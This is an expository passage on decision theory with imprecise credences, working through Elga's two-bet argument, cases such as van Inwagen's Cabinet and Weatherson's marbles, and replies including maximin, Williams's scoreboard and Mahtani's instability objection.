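One such choice is to delay. Peter van Inwagen imagines a machine called the Cabinet, which changes the person who enters it so that it is indeterminate whether she survives. Suppose someone who is about to enter can pay $10 now for an investment that will pay her $25 if she survives. She can also refuse, or take $1 to decide later, before she goes in. Some members of her representor are certain that she will survive, and the others are certain that she won't. If q is the chance that she will invest if she delays, her options have these values:

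| Option | If she is certain to survive | If she is certain not to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | $15 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Delay | 1 + 15q | 1 − 10q |

Delaying is the best option according to the first group only if q is above 14/15, and according to the second only if q is below 1/10. If she is equally likely to invest or refuse later, delaying is worth $8.50 according to the first group, which is less than the $15 from investing now. According to the second group, it is worth −$4, which is worse than refusing. Liberal therefore forbids her to delay, although accepting a dollar to wait seems sensible when she can't decide.

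Brian Weatherson gives a simpler example. An urn contains red and black marbles in an unknown mix, and a person can choose a bet that pays $1 if the next marble is red, a bet that pays $1 if it is black, or 45 cents for certain. On any precise credence, one of the colours is at least 50% likely, so a bet on it is worth at least 50 cents. Taking the 45 cents is therefore not the best choice on any precise credence, but a cautious person might well take it.

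Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, discusses a third case, which she calls the problem of cheap evidence. In Lennertz's version, someone has complicated evidence about whether her favourite team won last night. She knows that it makes a win either 99% or 1% likely, but she can't work out which, so her credence is the set {0.01, 0.99}. She can win $100 by guessing the result correctly, and for $20 she can first phone a friend who knows it. Phoning guarantees her $80. But guessing without phoning has an expected value of $99 on either credence in the set, if she guesses a win on 0.99 or a loss on 0.01. So phoning doesn't maximize expected value on either credence, though it seems the obvious thing to do.

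### Repairing the rule

The most direct repair is to add intermediate members. Any credence between 0.2 and 0.8 that the team won would justify the call. In the Cabinet case, if q is 1/2, a credence in survival between 0.32 and 0.48 would justify delay. At 0.4, investing now and refusing are both worth $0, while delaying is worth $1. But adding intermediate members doesn't solve Weatherson's marbles case, because no precise credence gives both bets a value below 45 cents.

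The intermediate members may also not belong in these representors. The football fan knows that her evidence doesn't make a win 50% likely. In the Cabinet case, someone with a credence of 0.4 seems to treat survival as an unknown fact, when the machine is supposed to leave no fact to know. Requiring every representor to include all the values between any two it contains would rule out {0.01, 0.99}, but Moss argues against this requirement.

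Lennertz doesn't change the fan's representor but lets her accept a probability of about 50%, although no member of her representor has that value. He notes that Moss made a similar suggestion in "Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy". People can sensibly accept probabilities outside their range in other cases too. Someone whose credence that her keys are in the office runs from 1% to 5% might accept 25% because her partner won't help her look otherwise. Lennertz's view explains why the fan may make the call, but it doesn't require her to. She could also accept 99% and guess straight away, which he calls "risky or foolhardy" more than irrational. He doesn't offer a full theory of which probabilities it is rational to accept, so it is unclear how far a person may depart from her representor.

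The order of the choices also matters. In Moss's version, the fan first decides whether to phone and then guesses. Lennertz thinks the puzzle arises in either order, but that Moss's solution depends on this order. If the fan doesn't phone, she may identify with either member when she guesses. Suppose she is equally likely to guess a win or a loss. Not phoning is then worth only $50, the average of $99 and $1, according to the member that assigns 99% to a win. It is worth the same according to the other member, so both sanction the call. At least one member sanctions it however likely she is to guess a win. Uncertainty about her later choice therefore makes phoning attractive, whereas in the Cabinet case it made delay unattractive.

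Attitudes to risk explain least where the members assign the most extreme probabilities. On a member that assigns a win 99%, the call is permissible only if the fan prefers a certain $80 to a 99% chance of $100, which would take extreme caution. In the Cabinet case, each member assigns her survival a probability of 0 or 1, so the only risk is that she will make the wrong choice later, and disliking risk makes delay look worse. With the marbles, an ordinary dislike of risk could explain taking the 45 cents. But the same person should then prefer 45 cents to a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If she would rather bet on the coin, her attitude to risk can't explain why she won't bet on either colour.

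Another approach is to combine the members' preferences. Averaging the values they give each option solves the fan's problem, since each guess is worth $50 on average and the call is worth $80. It doesn't help with the marbles, where the average value of at least one bet is 50 cents or more. In the Cabinet case, the result depends on how much weight each group gets. With equal weights and q at 1/2, investing now is worth $2.50 and delaying is worth $2.25, but slightly more weight on the members that assign probability 0 to her survival would make delaying the best option.

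A more lenient method permits an option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. Builes and colleagues use a rule like this for guesses. Applied to actions, it permits the call, the delay and, if the person's credence in each colour extends below 0.45, the certain 45 cents. It permits the delay, for instance, because the members that prefer investing now to delaying are not the ones that prefer refusing. But the rule also permits the fan to guess without phoning, and it permits refusing each of Elga's bets taken separately. No member ranks the 45 cents first, so Moss could adopt the rule only by giving up the idea that a person always does what is best according to a single member she identifies with.

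## How do other defenders of imprecise credences answer Elga?

Moss allows that someone may sometimes refuse both of Elga's bets. Many other defenders of imprecise credences agree with Elga that refusing both is irrational and look for a rule that forbids it. Some let the person's first choice limit her second, while others have her think about the second bet before she answers the first. A few reject Elga's premise, or accept it but deny that there is a fact about which refusal was the mistake.

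### Letting the first choice limit the second

Brian Weatherson's rule, Caprice, is one source of the sequence proposal that Elga criticises. Under Caprice, a set of decisions is reasonable only if a single member of the person's representor recommends all of them, which rules out refusing both bets. James Joyce's reply, in "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making" (2010), is similar, and Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, suggests classing the two together. Joyce requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another. He also allows "pragmatic sharpening", in which she settles on narrower credences for the purpose of acting.

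It isn't unusual for two things to be permissible separately but not together. In *Decision Making Under Indeterminacy*, Robbie Williams gives the example of dating, where someone may be in a relationship with either of two people but usually not with both. A pair of bets is odd because the first choice is already over when the second is made, and refusing the second bet seems permissible even to someone who remembers refusing the first. Williams finds this awkward but not contradictory.

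Williams is more worried that a person can't use a rule about whole sequences to decide how to answer the offer in front of her. She would need a plan for every offer she might ever receive, and nobody can make one. He therefore proposes the rule Moss calls Restrictive, which he pictures as a scoreboard. Each time the person acts, she crosses off the members that didn't sanction the act.

Williams also suggests that she choose at random among the permitted acts, giving each act a chance equal to the share of members recommending it. Suppose her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and every number in the range counts equally. The members above 0.6 recommend refusing Bet A and make up 2/7 of the range, while those below 0.4 recommend refusing Bet B and make up 3/7. If she chose independently each time, she would refuse both bets about one time in eight. With the scoreboard, refusing Bet A leaves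 only members above 0.6, which all recommend accepting Bet B, so she never refuses both. Accepting Bet A makes her more likely to refuse Bet B, so her overall chance of refusing Bet B is still 3/7.

All these proposals face the Sally objection, since they require Sally to accept Bet B if she has refused Bet A but not if she was never offered Bet A. Williams's scoreboard doesn't change Sally's beliefs, so the only difference between the two cases is what the scoreboard lists. Elga can ask why Sally should care about that, just as he asked why she should care about an old plan. Williams answers that following the scoreboard is a practical way to make one's whole course of action permissible. This answer will satisfy only someone who already thinks a sequence of choices can be irrational, and Hedden denies that it can.

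Williams has a more ambitious reply, which he calls "mind-making". The person assumes that she acts rationally and observes that she refused Bet A. Refusing would have been irrational if her credence in rain were below 0.6, so she rules out the members below 0.6. The two Sallys would then have different beliefs, so different choices could be rational for them. But Williams developed this idea for questions that have no factual answer, such as whether someone survives van Inwagen's Cabinet. An arbitrary decision can't get the facts wrong in those cases, but it can when the question is whether it will rain. Someone who grew more confident of rain because she had refused a bet would be making the same mistake as Elga's poncho-wearer.

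Jonathan Weisberg's suggestion, which Mahtani mentions, may help these proposals more. He thinks Elga treats the person's response to the two offers sometimes as one action and sometimes as two. If it is one action, a Sally who has refused Bet A is halfway through an action that the other Sally never began. The defender would still have to explain why two answers that Sally gives separately count as a single action.

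### Thinking about Bet B before answering Bet A

Maximin expected utility (maximin) compares options by their lowest expected utility. Over the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value of Bet A is −$5, at 0.8, and that of Bet B is −$7.50, at 0.1. Refusing is worth $0 at every credence in the range, so she would refuse either bet if it were offered alone.

It is tempting to conclude, as Elga originally did, that she could refuse both. Teddy Seidenfeld pressed him on the point in a long email correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defended maximin against his objection. The mistake is to evaluate each bet as if the other didn't exist. The person knows that both are coming, so she should consider where each answer will lead:

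| Answer to Bet A | Answer to Bet B | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | $5 |
| Accept | Refuse | −$5 |
| Refuse | Accept | −$7.50 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 |

If she accepts Bet A, she will then accept Bet B, because $5 is better than −$5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because $0 is better than −$7.50. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and $0, so she accepts Bet A. In his 2012 corrections, Elga conceded that maximin "escapes the criticisms" in his paper.

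Maximin also does well against the Sally objection. Whether Sally has refused Bet A or never had the chance to take it, accepting Bet B has the same minimum of −$7.50, so she refuses in both cases. The rule does treat her differently if she has accepted Bet A. But as Mahtani points out, Bet B then removes a risk instead of creating one, which matters to a cautious person. Maximin prevents the foolish sequence only at the first step. If Sally refused Bet A by mistake, she should refuse Bet B too under this rule.

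Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, says this reasoning works only if the person knows her own credences and is certain that her credence in H won't change, that she will choose rationally when the second offer comes, and that she will remember what she did about the first. Chandler proves that under these conditions, anyone who follows maximin accepts at least one bet, however wide or narrow her range.

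The proof has two cases. If her lowest credence in H is above 0.4, Bet B has a positive expected value according to every member, so she would accept it after refusing Bet A. If her lowest credence is 0.4 or less, refusing Bet A is worth at most $0 according to the member with that credence, whatever she does next. Accepting Bet A, however, is worth at least $5 according to every member, because she will add Bet B unless Bet A alone has a minimum expected value of at least $5. She therefore accepts Bet A.

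Someone with a precise credence doesn't need this self-knowledge. As long as her credence stays the same, she will accept at least one bet even if she never thinks ahead. Chandler replies that Elga gives no reason to require this of people who can't foresee their own choices. The reply seems strong, because Elga's bettor hears about both bets in advance, and a perfectly rational person would presumably know what she will choose.

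Looking ahead does not help the permissive rule in the same way. Chandler considers a representor with only two members, one that assigns H probability 1 and another that assigns it probability 0. Whatever the person does about Bet A, accepting Bet B will be best according to one member and refusing it will be best according to the other. The rule permits either choice, so she can't work out what she will do. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B. According to the member that assigns H probability 1, accepting Bet A is then worth −$2.50 and refusing it is worth $7.50. The rule therefore permits her to refuse Bet A, and the other member then makes it permissible to refuse Bet B as well.

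Rohan Sud's forward-looking rule (2014) avoids this by forbidding choices that could become part of a bad sequence. It requires her to accept Bet A, because refusing it could lead to refusing both bets, while accepting it couldn't lead to any sequence that every member rejects. This seems too strict, since members above 0.6 think her best course is to refuse Bet A and accept Bet B. Bradley notes that the rule also fails on Peter Hammond's earlier version of the problem, where either first choice could lead to a bad sequence.

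One drawback of maximin is that it can require a person to pay to avoid information, a result that Elga traces to Seidenfeld. A coin puzzle from Roger White, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows how. Someone writes "rain" on one side of a fair coin and "no rain" on the other, putting whichever is true of tomorrow on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. He tosses the coin and offers a second person a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she looks at the coin, her credence in heads is 0.5, and the bet is worth $2.50 to her.

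If she looks and sees "rain", the coin has landed heads if and only if it will rain, so her credence in heads becomes the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If she sees "no rain", it becomes the range from 0.2 to 0.9. Either way, the bet's minimum expected value is now negative, so she will refuse it. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to $2.50 not to look. Bradley's more basic complaint is that maximin ranks all of a person's options, although one reason for accepting imprecise credences was that people sometimes can't rank all their options.

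### Is it always irrational to refuse both?

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands. He assumes, for instance, that a rational person can never look back and find that another sequence of choices open to her would certainly have done better. They reply that this requirement doesn't help someone deciding now, who should make the best choice still available. In their view, a decision theory is at fault if it obliges people to give up a sure gain, but not if it merely permits them to, and the permissive rule never obliges the bettor to refuse both bets.

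The point about retrospect isn't very persuasive here, because the bettor can see before the first offer that refusing both bets will cost her $5. Their comparison with values is better. If Elga's argument worked, they say, a similar argument would show that no goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Hedden's traveller, who can't rank a scuba trip against a safari, may also end up with $50 less than she could have had. Elga could accept that rational people must be able to rank everything they value, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from a case about two bets.

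Moss makes much the same comparison, but she excuses the loss only when the person has changed her mind. Bradley and Steele also permit someone to refuse both bets within a few seconds without changing her mind. They therefore have to call that person rational, while Moss can agree with Elga that she isn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every decision rule for imprecise credences had serious faults, this wouldn't show that imprecise credences misdescribe what a person should believe. Her evidence might require her to suspend judgment even if suspending judgment makes some decisions go badly. This is a fair reply to the inference from how she should act to what she should believe, but it doesn't tell her what to do.

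### A mistake with no definite time

Elga's premise makes it hard to say when the bettor who refuses both bets goes wrong. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats a person's representor as some philosophers treat vague words. There may be no fact about exactly where "red" stops applying on a colour chart, but a claim about redness is definitely true if it is true wherever one draws the line. Similarly, an action is definitely permissible if every credence function in the representor permits it, and definitely impermissible if none does. If they disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

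Roberts, who defends a similar view, holds that it is indeterminate whether the bettor may refuse Bet A, and likewise for Bet B. But refusing both is definitely foolish, because at least one refusal is a mistake on every credence in her set. On credences above 0.6, she should have accepted Bet B. On those below 0.4, she should have accepted Bet A, and on those in between, she should have accepted both. There is still no fact about which refusal was the foolish one.

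The two Sallys now face the same requirements, although it is indeterminate what those are. If the Sally who refused Bet A also refuses Bet B, she will definitely have made a mistake, but it doesn't follow that she must accept Bet B. According to the members with credences below 0.4, her mistake was refusing Bet A, and accepting Bet B would be a second mistake.

This is a neat answer to the Sally objection, but it doesn't tell Sally what to do. She might reasonably want to avoid definitely having been irrational. If so, she has a reason to accept Bet B that the other Sally lacks, and her past choice matters again. Williams offers a little more guidance. He says that someone who does what at least one member recommends is safe from neutral criticism, since any critic would have to favour some members over others. This argument protects each refusal taken separately, but not the two taken together.

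In his version, Roberts also concedes to Elga that a person with imprecise credences has an exact credence, though it is indeterminate which. Levi would reject this. Roberts believes that nobody who takes Levi's side can answer Elga, but the maximin reply suggests that they can.

Both versions also imply that Ellsberg's preference for known odds is definitely impermissible. Bradley raises this objection against both Rinard and Moss. Karge (2021) modifies the approach to deal with both Elga's bets and Ellsberg's urn.

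### Can the bettor predict herself?

The maximin reply works only if the bettor knows what she will do about Bet B. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences usually can't know this. Offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will happily buy it for 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents, but at 45 cents she will waver. If she has to answer, she may follow a passing feeling or toss a coin, and she could easily have answered differently with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares her to someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150.

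After refusing Bet A, the bettor can pay $10 for a chance to get back $25 if it rains. These are the same odds as paying 40 cents for the $1 ticket, a price well inside the range where she wavers. She therefore can't tell in advance what she will do, so she can't use the table above to make her first choice. A defender of maximin may answer that a person who resolves to follow the rule will know what she will do. Mahtani replies that ordinary sensible people do waver over such bets, and that this is a main reason for thinking their credences are imprecise, so a defence that works only for people who never waver would not cover the people it was meant to describe.

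Mahtani then strengthens Elga's challenge by requiring an adequate rule both to respect this instability and to imply that refusing both bets is irrational. The midpoint rule fails because it makes betting stable, and the permissive rule fails because it allows both refusals. Narrowing fails too, at least if people can waver over time. Suppose someone buys the ticket for 51 cents at ten o'clock, but the bookmaker loses his slips and returns five minutes later to offer the bet again. Mahtani thinks the buyer could now reasonably refuse the ticket even at 50 cents, but narrowing would have removed every member that permits this.

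The planning and sequence proposals do better because their defenders can say that people may waver in most situations but must coordinate their choices in special ones, such as when they know a good pair of bets is coming. Both proposals still face Elga's original objections, which Mahtani doesn't try to answer.

She grants that Moss has found cases in which someone who really changes her mind may rationally refuse both bets. To exclude them, she has the bookmaker offer the bets in quick succession, on a matter hardly worth agonising over. She thinks even Moss would call it irrational to refuse both bets in that case.

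Mahtani's criticism also applies to Elga's own view. If a person can have precise credences and still bet unstably, having them doesn't explain why she won't refuse both bets. If precise credences do guarantee stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone wavers. Elga could say that he means only perfect rationality, which nobody expects of ordinary people. Mahtani replies that refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense and ordinary people wouldn't do it, so a standard that none of them meets can't explain why they wouldn't.

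A simpler explanation may be that people avoid refusing both bets because they notice that accepting both wins $5. They could do this without having stable credences or following any rule about them. But this evaluates the two answers together, much as the planning and sequence proposals do, so it doesn't explain why Sally should accept Bet B once she has refused Bet A.

### The debate among effective altruists

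Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have recently discussed Elga's argument. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, warns that if our beliefs should be indeterminate, we may be "clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future". Another forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, describes a permissive rule on which a person prefers one option to another only if every member of their set of probability functions gives it a higher expected value. The worry is most serious under this rule. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo posted a link to Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote, "I very much agree subjective probabilities should be sharp". Grilo was therefore not concerned about an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another.

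Elga's bets don't fully support that confidence. They count against the permissive rule, but someone can keep imprecise credences, follow maximin and still rank all her options. Even a successful argument for precise credences wouldn't show which ones altruists should have, and different precise credences about the distant future could justify very different actions.
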